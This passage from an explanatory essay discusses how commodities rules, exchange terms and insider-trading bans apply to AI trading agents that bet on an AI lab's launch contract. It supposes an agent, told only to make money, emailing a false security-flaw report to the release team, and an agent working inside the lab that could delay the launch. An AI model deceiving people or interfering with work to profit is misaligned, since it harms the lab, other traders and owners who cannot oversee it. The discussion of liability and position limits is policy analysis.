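Suppose an AI agent holds No shares in the Lab X contract and sends the release team a false report of a security flaw. If the agent's owner told it to do so, the owner clearly used it to cheat. The case is harder to judge if the owner told the agent only to make money and never read its emails.

Rule 180.1 applies to a person who acts intentionally or recklessly. Giving a trading agent free use of email might count as reckless if its owner had seen it cheat before, but probably not if nothing had gone wrong. US commodities law also holds companies liable for what their employees and other agents do as part of their work, but it is unclear whether a court would treat an AI system as an agent in that sense. It is even less clear whether the model's developer would be liable, since it may not know that anyone is using the model to trade.

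Exchanges could settle much of this in their terms of service by making an account's owner responsible for whatever their trading agent does to affect a contract, even without the owner's knowledge. The exchange could then cancel the winnings and close the account without having to prove intent. Owners would have a good reason to keep the agent away from email, or at least to keep records of what it sends.

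The bans on trading by insiders also need updating. A rule for "employees" doesn't clearly cover an AI agent that writes code inside Lab X and could delay the launch. If an outside firm runs that agent and also bets on the launch date, the firm has a stake in the result and the means to influence it, even though nobody there works for Lab X.

Position limits have to apply to all of an owner's agents combined. With a limit of 2,000 shares per account, a developer with 1,000 agents could hold two million shares. A registered exchange that checks identities can add up those positions, but on a blockchain each agent can have its own wallet, and there may be nothing to show that the wallets share an owner.
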